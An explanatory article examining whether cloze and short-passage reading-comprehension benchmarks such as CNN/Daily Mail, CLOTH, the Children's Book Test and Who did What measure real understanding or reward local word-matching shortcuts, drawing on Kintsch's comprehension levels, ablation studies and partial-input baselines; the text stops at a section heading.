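# Do cloze and short-passage reading benchmarks measure understanding or local shortcuts?

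## What reading benchmarks and cloze tests are, and what "local" and "global" mean

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of texts and questions with known answers. Researchers run a language-processing system on it, count the correct answers, and compare the result with the scores of other systems and of people. Many of the questions are cloze items, in which the system has to restore a word or name missing from a sentence. Whether a high score is evidence that the system understood the text depends on what filling in the blanks required.

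Two blanks from the same story in CLOTH show how much that can vary. CLOTH is a benchmark of 99,433 questions that Xie, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers*, collected from English exams for Chinese school pupils. In the story, Nancy has a new job as a secretary and arrives early on her first morning. "She ___ the door open and found nobody there." The options are "turned", "pushed", "knocked" and "forced". People ordinarily open a door by pushing it, so a reader who had seen only this sentence would pick "pushed".

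Nancy then finds flowers on her desk, and the reader must complete the sentence "'But who could it be?' she began to ___" with "seek", "wonder", "work" or "ask". "Ask" fits the sentence about as well as "wonder", but an earlier part of the story rules it out, because the office was empty and Nancy had nobody to ask. A language model that Xie and colleagues tested with three sentences of context got this question wrong. However, "began to wonder" is a common phrase in stories, so a system could choose "wonder" from the phrase alone, without connecting it to the empty office, and still be marked correct.

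### Items, answers and scores

An item consists of a passage, a question and a correct answer, sometimes with a list of candidate answers. The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the task as a function *F* that takes a passage *C* and a question *Q* and returns the answer *A* = *F*(*C*, *Q*). Formats differ mainly in the kind of answer they allow.

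In a cloze item, *A* is the missing word or name. The blank may be inside the passage, as in Nancy's story, or in a separate sentence about the passage. In span extraction, *A* is an unbroken run of words that the system copies from the passage. For example, SQuAD, a well-known benchmark, has a paragraph on computational complexity theory and a question about the main attribute by which the theory classifies problems. The answer, "inherent difficulty", appears word for word in the paragraph. In multiple choice, the answer need not use the passage's wording. An item in RACE, a benchmark drawn from exams, has a passage about colds and flu and four possible reasons for being careful with used tissues, including a tidy classroom and the correct one, stopping the spread of illness. Liu and colleagues also include free answering, where the system composes a reply. They judge, without measuring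 it, that cloze items are the easiest to build and score but test understanding poorly, because the answer is always a word or a name.

For cloze and multiple-choice items the usual score is accuracy, the share of items that the system gets right. A copied span can be partly right, so researchers who use span items also report F1, which rewards overlap. It combines precision (the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the system produced):

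F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the system answers "their inherent difficulty". Two of its three words are right and it leaves out no correct words, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Exact-match scoring would give it zero.

An accuracy figure needs a baseline for comparison. The obvious one is chance, the score that random guessing would earn, which is 25% with four options, as in CLOTH. But chance can be a misleadingly low baseline. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) introduced a benchmark built from CNN and Daily Mail news stories. Its articles contain about 26 named people, places and other entities on average, so a random pick among them would be right roughly 4% of the time. However, the entity that the article mentions most often is the correct answer for 30.5% of the CNN items and 25.6% of the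 Daily Mail ones, so a system could score several times higher than chance without looking at the question.

### From readability to machine reading

Wilson Taylor proposed the cloze test in *Journalism Quarterly* in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is. The tester deletes words from a passage and asks several people to fill them in. The more words they restore, the more readable the text. Taylor took the name from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to complete a familiar pattern, as when people see a broken circle as a whole one.

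Taylor deliberately deleted words mechanically. In an ordinary fill-in-the-blank exam, the examiner picks words that test particular points of knowledge. Taylor distinguished the cloze procedure from such exams in a passage quoted in Matuschak's notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure", but people now call both kinds cloze. Its purpose also shifted. Taylor (1956), in *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"*, reported that the technique also reflected differences between readers in comprehension, intelligence and knowledge, so a single score mixes all three.

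When a tester deletes words mechanically, such as every seventh word, some of the blanks will depend on the grammar of the phrase around them and others on constraints from much further away in the text (Chapelle and Abraham, 1990). A tester who wants only one kind has to choose the words by hand. Language-testing researchers have long disagreed over how wide a context a typical blank depends on, even for human readers.

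Machine-learning researchers took up the cloze format around 2015 because it let them generate questions automatically. Neural networks need a great many examples to learn from, but the existing collections of passages with questions had only hundreds, according to Hermann and colleagues, which was enough to test a system but not to train one. CNN and the Daily Mail printed bullet-point summaries beside their articles, and a program could turn each bullet into a cloze question by blanking out one name and using the article as the passage. This produced about 1.4 million questions, by the count in *NewsQA* (2016), a later benchmark of questions about news. The MSR Sentence Completion Challenge, an earlier benchmark that relied on human design, had 1,040.

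Xie and colleagues argue that a program that places blanks without regard to what they test will produce many that test very little. They trained a neural network on blanks in random positions, with randomly drawn wrong options, and it scored 81.5% on items of that kind. The same type of network, trained and tested on the teachers' items, scored 48.4%. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between real automatic and teacher-written benchmarks, since makers of automatic cloze sets usually draw the wrong options from the passage, which makes them harder to rule out than random words.

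### Microstructure, macrostructure and the situation model

Psychologists who study reading already had terms for how much of a text a reader has to connect. In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) proposed that a reader breaks a text into propositions, small units of meaning such as PUSH (NANCY, DOOR). Two propositions cohere if they share an element, such as the door in this example. Working memory is small, so the reader takes in a few propositions at a time, holds on to some of them, and checks whether the next batch connects with those. If it does not, the reader searches back through the earlier text and, if that fails, infers a proposition that bridges the gap. The network of individual propositions and their relations is the *microstructure* of the text.

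Links of this kind are not enough to make a text coherent, because every sentence could share a noun with the one before it and the text could still have no overall topic. Kintsch and van Dijk therefore add a *macrostructure*, the gist of the text as a whole, which the reader derives from the microstructure by three operations. Deletion drops propositions that nothing later depends on. Generalization replaces a sequence of propositions with a broader one. Construction replaces a sequence describing the normal parts of an event, such as paying, with the event itself, such as shopping. The reader can apply these operations again to their output, so a long text may have several layers of gist. The gist of Nancy's story, which no single sentence of it fully contains, might be that a new secretary finds flowers on her desk every Monday and learns that the company sends them to keep up morale.

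Kintsch and Rawson (2005), in *Comprehension*, call the two structures together the *textbase*, the meaning that the text itself expresses. A reader can have a correct textbase and still not understand what the text describes. In their example, a reader who formed only the textbase of a passage about heart valves could repeat the sentences and say they were about valves, but could not work out how the heart functions. To do that, the reader has to combine the text with prior knowledge into a *situation model*. Van Dijk and Kintsch (1983, quoted by Gernsbacher) described this as a mental representation of the events, actions and people that a text is about. By the late 1990s, many researchers treated building a coherent situation model as the same thing as understanding a text (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998).

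How far apart the relevant pieces of a text lie is a separate question from how much the reader must build from them, so the situation model is not simply the largest of these three. Kintsch and Rawson give a twelve-word example: "The turtle sat on a log. A fish swam under the log." Readers conclude at once that the turtle was above the fish, which neither sentence states, by picturing the scene. They build this situation model from two adjacent sentences. Conversely, a reader can often identify the main topics of a long article from its headings without picturing anything.

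The machine-reading literature tends to conflate "global" with "deep". *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020), which applies Kintsch's levels to benchmark design, places the macrostructure inside the situation model and so does not separate the two. Kintsch and Rawson's arrangement is more useful for judging a benchmark because it allows for items that are deep and local, or global and shallow.

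*Local inference* means reaching the answer from the words in or around a single sentence. *Global comprehension* means combining information from distant parts of a text into one account of what it says. Local inference can still require a reader to work out something the text doesn't state. In "Fred parked the car. He locked the door", another of Kintsch and Rawson's examples, a reader uses knowledge about cars to infer that the door belongs to the car.

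A *shortcut*, by contrast, is a way to reach the correct answer without using the skill the test is meant to measure. Hermann and colleagues point to a Daily Mail headline about a bra that helps women "beat breast X". Simple word statistics from that newspaper would supply "cancer" without the article, so they disguised the names in their benchmark. Sugawara and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, wanders off and finally enters a forest. The question is "Where did she wander after escaping?" It is meant to make the reader work out who "she" is and recognise the climb as an escape, but a system might find the answer by looking for a place name after seeing the word "where". They contrast it with a question about what would have happened had the mother been awake, which requires the reader to imagine a situation the passage never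 describes.

Whether local inference counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for. About a quarter of the CLOTH blanks test grammar, and a pupil who fills one in from the neighbouring words has done what the teacher wanted. Local inference becomes a problem when someone cites the total score as evidence that a system can follow a story.

### The claim, and two kinds of length

*A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) states that cloze tests built on short snippets are prone to "mostly local inference but not much reasoning and commonsense knowledge". This criticism is a fair summary of what many people in the field believe, and it contains more than one claim.

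The distinction between local and global concerns both distance and depth, and the turtle and parked car examples show that an item can be local in one sense but not the other. Showing that one sentence is enough to answer an item would therefore not show that the item needs no commonsense. The span that counts as local also varies. Sang and colleagues give individual scenes of a story as their example of local structure, while Xie and colleagues draw the line at a single sentence, so the same item could be local by the first standard and global by the second.

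The survey's evidence is also narrower than its claim. It cites one study, *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016), which dealt with news, while the survey is about stories. The passages were not especially short either. Hermann and colleagues report that the CNN articles in their training data average 762 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the Daily Mail articles 813. If cloze items on texts of that length need only local inference, short snippets cannot be the whole explanation.

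The phrase "short snippets" blurs the difference between how long a passage is and how much of it is needed to answer an item. Length only sets an upper limit on how much can be needed. A test maker can ask a question about a novel that can be answered from a single sentence. The rest of the novel is then unnecessary for answering that item, although a system may still have to find the right sentence in it.

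CLOTH passages average 313 words, or about 18 sentences, but most questions don't seem to require reading that much. Xie and colleagues had crowd workers label 3,000 of the questions, and only about 22% were labeled as needing information from outside the sentence with the blank. The labels are rough. Xie and colleagues concede that a careless worker could label "She ___ them and they were sweet" as a one-sentence item without noticing that "they" refers to flowers mentioned earlier.

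In a second experiment, which did not depend on anyone's labels, Xie and colleagues showed people only the sentence with the blank and asked them to choose the best option. They were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 85.9% for people who had the whole passage. Teachers wrote this benchmark by hand, and its passages are about 18 sentences long, so seeing the other 17 or so sentences raised human accuracy by less than 15 percentage points.

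## How cloze questions are made from news and children's books, and how nearby words answer them

Teachers chose the blanks in CLOTH by hand, while larger cloze benchmarks use programs to choose them. A program's rules affect how closely a question resembles a sentence in the passage, and a system can often find the answer by looking for that similar sentence.

### From a news article to a test item

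Hermann and colleagues collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Their program blanks out the names in each bullet-point summary one at a time, so a bullet with three names can yield three questions. The names in the article are the candidate answers. The researchers dropped articles of more than 2,000 tokens, along with any question whose answer did not appear in the article.

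One Daily Mail item comes from a story about Jeremy Clarkson, a television presenter whom the BBC dropped after he attacked a producer. The question is "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the answer is Oisin Tymon. Anyone who had followed the news that week could fill in the blank without reading the article.

To prevent this, Hermann and colleagues disguised the names. A coreference system, a program that works out which expressions refer to the same thing, first grouped the mentions of each person, place or organisation, so "Clarkson" and "Jeremy Clarkson" went into one group. Each group then got a marker, such as ent212 for Clarkson and ent193 for Tymon. The researchers shuffled the markers each time an item was loaded, to keep a system from learning over many articles that ent212 tends to be a television presenter. The finished question reads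 "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says".

Hermann and colleagues conclude that performance on these items "truly measures reading comprehension capability". That claim is too strong, because replacing names with markers blocks only one shortcut, using prior knowledge about the names. Every other word of the article and the question stays in place, so a system can still count how often each marker appears and look at the words beside it.

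Chen and colleagues point out that replacing names with markers makes the task easier in some ways and harder in others. It helps systems a good deal, because the coreference program has already done some of the work of connecting sentences. But the program's mistakes can lead to wrong answers. In one item, it failed to link "Kate Middleton" with "The Duchess of Cambridge" and gave the same woman two markers. A system picked one marker, but the answer key had the other.

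Other items became ambiguous once markers replaced the names. One question was "car bomb detonated near police vehicle in X, deputy governor says". The article mentions both a city and the province around it, and either would fit after "in". A reader who saw the real names might guess which one a journalist would have written, but with markers there is little basis for choosing, and Hermann and colleagues themselves call the item unanswerable.

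### Twenty-one sentences from a children's book

Stories seldom come with bullet-point summaries, so *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) makes questions from the stories themselves. Its Children's Book Test uses 108 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works. A program takes 21 consecutive sentences from a chapter. The first 20 are the passage, and the 21st, with one word missing, is the question. The ten candidate answers are the right word and nine others that the program draws at random from the same text, matching the right word's class where it can. The missing word may be a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition. Later researchers mostly used the questions about names and common nouns, since people need the passage more for those.

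In one item, a new teacher, Esther, hears that a Mr. Cropper opposed hiring her and that his sons will make trouble. Cropper then drives her home and turns out to be charming. The passage ends with "Esther felt relieved", and the question is "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little." The answer is Baxter, the man who had warned her. To work this out, a reader has to connect the warning at the start with Baxter, whose name first appears in the fifteenth sentence, and then with Cropper's good manners near the end.

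In this example, the nearby words favor Cropper, but the correct answer is Baxter. Cropper's name appears four times in the passage and Baxter's once. Cropper's name also follows "that Mr." in an earlier sentence, as the blank does. An automatic method can therefore produce a question that requires several distant sentences to answer. However, choosing among the ten candidates is easier than it looks, because the passage has too few names to fill the list. It therefore includes words such as "fingers" and "spite", which don't fit after "Mr."

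The same method also produces questions that can be answered from a single sentence. *Knowledgeable Reader* (Mihaylov and Frank, 2018) discusses one in which someone bends down to a bird, "brushed aside the feathers from his ___, and kissed his closed eyes gently". The answer is "head", and the twenty preceding sentences are unnecessary. Matching words is not enough, though, because a system needs to know that eyes are part of a head. When Mihaylov and Frank gave a reading system access to a database of commonsense facts, its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 67.6% on common nouns and by about one point on names.

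The method needs no human labour, so it scales easily. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, applied it to more than 10,000 books to make BookTest, which has 14.1 million training items. They then trained an existing system, the Attention Sum Reader, on BookTest. The reader scores every word in the passage for relevance and adds up the scores of each candidate's mentions. Its accuracy on the common-noun questions of the Children's Book Test rose from 63.4% to 80.8%. A combination of several such systems reached 83.7%, above the 81.6% that Hill and colleagues had measured for people.

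A system can match the average human score and still fail on items that most people can answer. Bajgar and colleagues took 100 validation items that their combined system had got wrong and gave them to ten people from their laboratory, none of them a native English speaker. These people answered 66% of the name items and 82% of the noun items correctly.

### Why the names in old books matter now

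Hill and colleagues kept the original names in the text because they wanted to encourage systems that bring background knowledge to a story. When they replaced the ten candidates with markers as a test, their best system's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 58.1% on names and from 63.0% to 47.3% on common nouns. The system therefore kept most of its accuracy on names without any information about what the names were.

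Undisguised names are a bigger problem for later large language models, because the models may have been trained on the books. Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, that the model scored 93.3% on common nouns and 89.1% on names. They used the validation items because one of the test books, *The Jungle Book*, was in GPT-2's training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives no score for GPT-3 because almost the entire benchmark was in its training data.

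Researchers have since used this weakness to detect memorised books. *Speak, Memory* (2023) describes a "name cloze", a passage of 40 to 60 tokens from a book with one name removed and no other names left in. The name should be nearly impossible to guess from the context, so a system that supplies it has probably memorised the book. *OWL* (2025) used the same kind of test and found high recall for famous titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* and almost none for obscure ones. *Beyond Math* (2024) returns to disguising names, and proposes disrupting character names to separate recall of a text from reasoning about it. A current model's high score on a well-known children's book is therefore weak evidence of either local or global reading.

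### Matching a window of five words

The systems of 2015 and 2016 had no such memory, so they had to find the answer in the passage, and surprisingly crude methods worked.

Hermann and colleagues tried a word-distance rule as a baseline. For each candidate answer, the rule aligns the blank in the question with the candidate's position in the article, then adds up the distances from each question word to its nearest copy in the article. It picks the candidate with the smallest total. The rule answered 50.9% of the CNN test questions correctly, against 40.2% for a more elaborate method that analysed who did what to whom. One question was "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown", and the article said that Hanks "is good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". The distance rule picked Jepson because the question's words appear close to her name in the article.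 The more elaborate method detected neither the friendship nor the management relationship.

Hill and colleagues built a system that learns which nearby words matter. For every mention of a candidate in the passage, it stores a window of five words: the candidate, the two words before it and the two words after. It makes a similar window around the blank. In Esther's story, the blank's window is "that Mr. ___ had exaggerated", and one of Cropper's is "that Mr. Cropper would carry". The system turns each window into a list of numbers, a vector, using a separate table of word values for each of the five positions. It then compares each passage window *cᵢ* with the question window *q* by multiplying the two vectors. The score of a candidate *e* is

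score(*e*) = Σᵢ exp(*cᵢ* · *q*) / Σⱼ exp(*cⱼ* · *q*)

where the upper sum runs over the windows around *e* and the lower one over all the windows in the passage. Since each mention adds to the upper sum, a candidate that appears often has an advantage. The rest of the question, beyond two words on either side of the blank, plays no part.

This system scored 66.8% on the CNN test items, three points higher than the best system of Hermann and colleagues, which processed the whole article. On the Children's Book Test, a version that stored windows got 49.3% of the names right, compared with 31.8% for a version that stored whole sentences and had the same basic training. An extra training step, in which the system guesses which window supports the answer and learns to prefer it, raised the window version's score to 66.6%.

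The gap between windows and sentences is probably due partly to the systems of the time, which were poor at encoding a whole sentence in one vector, so it doesn't show that the other words in a sentence are useless. The CNN result is harder to attribute to weak systems, because five words around each name were enough to answer two thirds of the items. The system still had to search an article of several hundred words for those five, but it did not have to connect the pieces it found.

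### Eight features and a ranking rule

Chen and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was easier than people thought and built a deliberately old-fashioned system to find out. For each candidate *e* in a passage *p* with a question *q*, their classifier computes a list of features, *f*(*e*), and combines them into a score. They state the goal of training as a ranking rule: the weights θ should make the correct answer *a* score higher than every other candidate in the passage,

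θ · *f*(*a*) > θ · *f*(*e*) for every *e* ≠ *a*.

They trained the ranking with LambdaMART, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another. To see which features mattered, they removed one at a time and measured accuracy on the CNN development set, data held back for such checks. With all eight features, the classifier scored 67.1%.

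| Feature of a candidate | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Whether it occurs in the passage | 67.1% |
| Whether it occurs in the question | 67.0% |
| How often it occurs in the passage | 63.7% |
| Where it first occurs in the passage | 65.9% |
| Whether the one or two words beside it match those beside the blank (n-gram match) | 60.5% |
| How close the question's words are to it (word distance) | 65.4% |
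| Whether it shares a sentence with another name or a verb from the question | 66.0% |
| Whether it has the same grammatical link to some word as the blank has | 65.6% |

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question begins "it's clear entity0 is leaning toward ___" and then attributes the remark to an expert. In the article, an expert who follows "entity0's operations" tells an interviewer that "it's clear entity0 is leaning toward entity60". If we treat this sentence as the whole passage, we can score the correct answer, entity60, and entity0 by hand and compare them.

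The n-gram match compares the words beside the blank with the words beside each candidate. Both "toward" and "leaning toward" come directly before the blank and directly before entity60, which makes two matches. The words beside entity0 match nothing. Frequency favours the wrong candidate, since entity0 occurs twice in the sentence and entity60 once.

Word distance measures how far the content words before the blank ("clear", "entity0" and "leaning") land from their copies in the article when the blank is lined up with a candidate answer. If the blank is lined up with entity60, all three words land exactly on their copies, so the average distance is 0. If it is lined up with the second mention of entity0, each word lands four places too early, so the average is 4. The first mention of entity0 gives an even larger average.

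To combine these, suppose each n-gram match adds two points, each mention adds one, and each place of distance subtracts half a point. These weights are invented for the example.

| | entity60 | entity0 |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram matches | 2 | 0 |
| Mentions | 1 | 2 |
| Average word distance | 0 | 4 |
| Score | 4 + 1 − 0 = 5 | 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 |

The correct answer scores much higher than the others, and the calculation doesn't use the meaning of "leaning." If both texts said "blicking toward" instead, the scores would be the same.

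The Clarkson item is harder for this method. The article opens by reporting that the producer "allegedly struck by Jeremy Clarkson will not press charges". The words "will not" come right after both Clarkson's name and the blank, so the n-gram match favours Clarkson. But the question already names Clarkson, and a system can learn to count that against a candidate. The next clue is "producer", which comes directly before the blank and directly before Tymon's name in the article's second sentence. A human reader would combine the article's two sentences to infer that the producer who will not press charges is Tymon. A matching system could arrive at the same name without making that connection.

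### What Chen, Bolton and Manning found

The feature classifier scored 67.9% on the CNN test set, higher than every system from Hermann and colleagues and slightly higher than the best single system from Hill and colleagues. On the Daily Mail items, it scored 68.3%, slightly below the best earlier neural network's 69.0%.

In the ablation, removing n-gram match lowered accuracy the most, from 67.1% to 60.5%, and removing frequency had the second-largest effect. The drops look modest partly because the features overlap. When the words next to a candidate match the words next to the blank, the word distance is usually small too, so removing one feature leaves much of its information in the other. Removing the first feature made no difference because every candidate occurs in the passage.

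Chen and colleagues also built a neural network, a simplified version of one by Hermann and colleagues. It reads the passage in both directions and gives each word a vector that reflects its context. It then weights each vector by how well it fits the question, adds up the weighted vectors, and picks the name that best fits the total. This network scored 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail, about 7 to 10 points more than the network it was based on. Chen and colleagues thought their only important design change was a more flexible way of comparing the question with the passage. In their talk slides, they also wondered whether they had simply tuned the settings better.

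High scores for simple systems suggest that a task is easy but don't show why. So Chen and colleagues drew 100 items at random from the CNN development set and sorted them by hand. The table gives the number of items in each class and how many each system answered correctly.

| Class | Items | Feature classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13 | 13 (100%) | 13 (100%) |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 (78%) | 39 (95%) |
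| Partial clue | 19 | 14 (74%) | 17 (89%) |
| Multiple sentences | 2 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| Coreference error | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 (12%) | 1 (6%) |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

In an exact match, like the "leaning toward" item, the words around the blank also surround the answer in the passage. In a paraphrase, a single sentence of the passage rewords the question. In one question, for example, someone says he understands why a player won't come to his tournament. In the article, a man reports on his event's website that the player phoned to say he would not play. Recognising these as the same event takes more than comparing words, and the neural network gained most over the classifier on paraphrases.

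A partial clue can make an answer likely without confirming it. One question asks for the title of a book by entity2 that was made into a television film. In the article, entity2 insists that "his entity11 is not a religious book". A system can conclude from this that entity11 is a book by entity2 and choose it, even though the sentence does not mention a film.

Only two items needed more than one sentence. The one that Chen and colleagues print needed two consecutive sentences, so even it is close to local in terms of distance. In it, a speaker introduces entity17, who will be performing, and adds that "he's doing a his-and-her duet all by himself". The question repeats the remark and asks whom it was about, so the reader only has to know whom "he" refers to.

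### How far the hand-sorted sample carries

Chen and colleagues found that 2 of the 100 CNN items they sampled needed several sentences to answer, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 7% for the whole set. Hermann and colleagues had claimed, without giving a count, that a majority of items needed several sentences, and used this to explain why their elaborate method did badly. The sample is strong evidence against that claim.

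The order of the classes also affects the result. When an item fitted more than one class, Chen and colleagues put it in the earliest one. An item that most people would answer by combining several sentences therefore counts as a partial clue if one sentence gives enough of a hint. This rule makes sense if the aim is to find the least a system must do to answer correctly, but it makes 2% a minimum for how often people would use several sentences. Chen and colleagues did not report how often two people sorting the items would agree, but they listed all 100 so that others could check.

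They sorted only CNN items. The Daily Mail items may depend even more on nearby words, since Hermann and colleagues noticed that the newspaper's bullet points often share wording with the article, and the word-distance rule did better there (55.5%). The sample does not bear directly on the Children's Book Test, where the question is the next sentence of the story rather than a summary of anything in the passage. The item about Esther would have gone into the multiple-sentence class.

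The CNN passages average 32 sentences, so this finding isn't limited to short snippets. Hermann and colleagues found that their networks' accuracy fell slightly as articles got longer, but the effect was negligible beyond about 500 tokens. Nearby words can answer the questions because each question is made from a bullet point that usually restates one thing the article reports, and the article often reports it in one sentence.

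Replacing names with markers probably also made some questions easier. The coreference program gave "Clarkson" and "Jeremy Clarkson" the same marker, so the reader didn't have to work out that sentences using either name were about the same person. Some questions that needed only one sentence in the benchmark might have needed two in the original newspaper.

Chen and colleagues thought a person could not confidently answer a quarter of the 100 sampled items, 8 with coreference errors and 17 that were ambiguous or very hard. If the same share holds across the benchmark, a perfect reader would score about 75% plus a few lucky guesses, and the neural network, at 73.6%, was nearly there. Later results fit that estimate. Single systems in a table in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) cluster between 73% and 75% on CNN, and *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum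 Reader Network* (2016) says its own combined system may be close to the maximum. But because the estimate comes from only those 100 items, the 95% interval for the unanswerable share is about 17% to 35%, so the ceiling could be between 65% and 83% before guesses.

*NewsQA* states that the strongest systems nearly matched people on these items. The human figure of 75% cited for CNN was Chen and colleagues' estimate of how many items were answerable, not a score from testing a group of readers. A system that reaches 75% has answered most of the answerable items. Almost all of those need only one sentence, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system would follow a whole article.

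Chen and colleagues still called the benchmark valuable for training, and hoped that systems trained on it would help with harder tasks that had fewer examples. Their results support this view. The neural network correctly answered 39 of the 41 paraphrase items, and recognising that two differently worded sentences report the same event is a useful reading skill, even though it is a local one.

### Removing the easy items

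Because a summary resembles its article, *Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) takes the question and the passage from different news articles about the same events. The first sentence of one article, with a person removed, becomes the question. A search engine then finds the passage, a second article published within two weeks of the first. The program deletes the person's description along with the name, since "Apple founder" would reveal "Steve Jobs". It also rejects any passage with a sentence that shares more than 78% of its words with the question, or that repeats the five words on either side of the blank. The candidate answers are two to five people from the passage.

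Onishi and colleagues then filtered the items against four simple rules. One rule picks the person the passage mentions first, and another picks the person it mentions most often. The other two use word statistics from a large collection of news. One of these picks the name that best fits the words around the blank, and the other picks the most common surname. Before filtering, the most-mentioned person was the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 32% for random guessing.

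The filter does not throw out every item that a rule gets right, because that would make the rules informative in reverse: a system could learn that the most-mentioned person is never the answer. Instead, the program groups the items by which combination *C* of the four rules solves them, and chooses a share α(*C*) of each group to keep. It keeps as many items as possible,

maximise Σ α(*C*) |*T*(*C*)|,

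where |*T*(*C*)| is the number of items in the group, on condition that none of the four rules does better than chance on what remains. This removed 49.9% of the items and brought all four rules down to 32% or 33%.

Systems scored lower on the resulting dataset than on CNN, and how far they fell depended on how they worked. The Attention Sum Reader, which adds up a candidate's mentions and so does better when the answer appears often, dropped from 70% to 57%. Chen and colleagues' network dropped from 73% to 64%. The real losses are larger than they look, because guessing scores far higher with the new dataset's three or so candidates than with CNN's 26. Two people who tried 100 of the questions got 84 right.

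In his doctoral thesis, *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020), Onishi takes the gap between people and machines as a sign that the questions require deep understanding, but the gap could have other causes. In one item, a football manager may let a player leave "if the Bulgaria striker makes it clear he is unhappy", and the candidates are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. A careful reader can choose Berbatov because the article reports rumours of a move, but a football fan who knows he is Bulgarian can choose him without reading it. Unlike the CNN items, these keep the real names, so the benchmark allows a shortcut that Hermann and colleagues had blocked.

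The filter also works only against the four rules it was built on. A different rule puts each candidate into the blank and picks the version that shares the most words with a sentence in the passage. It still picked the right person 47% of the time.

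## Answering with the passage or the question taken away

The filter on *Who did What* targeted four rules, but a fifth rule still worked. A more general check is to remove part of every item, train a system on what remains, and count its correct answers. The result is called a *partial-input baseline*. If a system without the passage scores nearly as well as one with it, the benchmark is a poor test of reading, even if nobody can say which shortcut the system found.

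### How to damage an item

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps. The researcher chooses which part of the item to keep, strips the rest from the training and test items, trains a system from scratch on the stripped training items, and tests it on the stripped test items. A system trained on complete items might fail on stripped ones simply because they look unfamiliar, whereas one trained on stripped items has had thousands of chances to find a pattern in what remains.

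Many reading systems pick their answer out of the passage, so they cannot answer if it is deleted. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, therefore randomized parts of each item instead. For the question-only tests, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. For the passage-only tests, they kept each passage and its correct answer but paired them with a randomly chosen question.

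The resulting scores are hard to compare because chance differs so much between benchmarks. A rough correction is to suppose that a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, so *k* = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

With ten candidates, an accuracy of 50.6% gives *k* = 45%. Real systems often narrow the candidates down without settling on one, so *k* is only a rough measure.

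### What Kaushik and Lipton found

Kaushik and Lipton used the Gated Attention Reader for the cloze benchmarks and QANet for SQuAD. The Gated Attention Reader is a neural network that processes the passage several times and then adds up the scores of each candidate answer's mentions. QANet was one of the best systems on SQuAD at the time. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores and the others are accuracies, all in per cent.

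| Benchmark | Chance | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 10 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 10 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CNN | about 4 | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who did What | about 32 | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD (F1) | near 0 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

"Question only" has an unusual meaning in the Children's Book Test, where the question is the 21st sentence of an extract with one word missing. The system fills the blank using the rest of that sentence and a list of ten words, and it got about half the items right that way. Adding the twenty preceding sentences of story raised its score by 24 points on names and 17 on common nouns, but it earned most of its common-noun score without them. On verbs and prepositions, a weaker system, a key-value memory network, did slightly better without the story than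 with it (55.7% against 52.5% on verbs).

The passage-only score on *Who did What* is more surprising. Even after its makers' filtering, a system given the wrong question still chose the right person 52.2% of the time. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people, since the benchmark keeps their real names. On CNN, where markers replace the names, the passage-only score was 38.3%, not far above the 30.5% from always picking the most-mentioned entity.

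The question-only score of 25.6% on CNN is harder to explain, because the markers carry no information about who is who and a system with only the question should do little better than 4%. The paper doesn't report whether each entity appeared among the random words as often as it did in the article. If it did, the system could still have counted mentions.

SQuAD looks far better than the rest, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually well designed. Some of that difference comes from the format, because a system that must copy out a run of words has no short list of answers to guess from, so its chance score is close to zero. Even so, later language models also do badly without the paragraph. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models from the open OLMo family answered between 2% and 6% of the original SQuAD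 questions without it. The same models got 36% to 61% on BoolQ, but those scores are not evidence of a shortcut because the questions have yes-or-no answers.

Kaushik and Lipton also judge CNN the most carefully designed of the cloze benchmarks they tried, although Chen and colleagues found only 2 items in 100 that needed more than one sentence. These findings are compatible because a system needs both the question and the passage even to match a question with the one sentence that restates it. A partial-input baseline can show that a system needs something from the passage, but not how much.

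### One sentence instead of twenty

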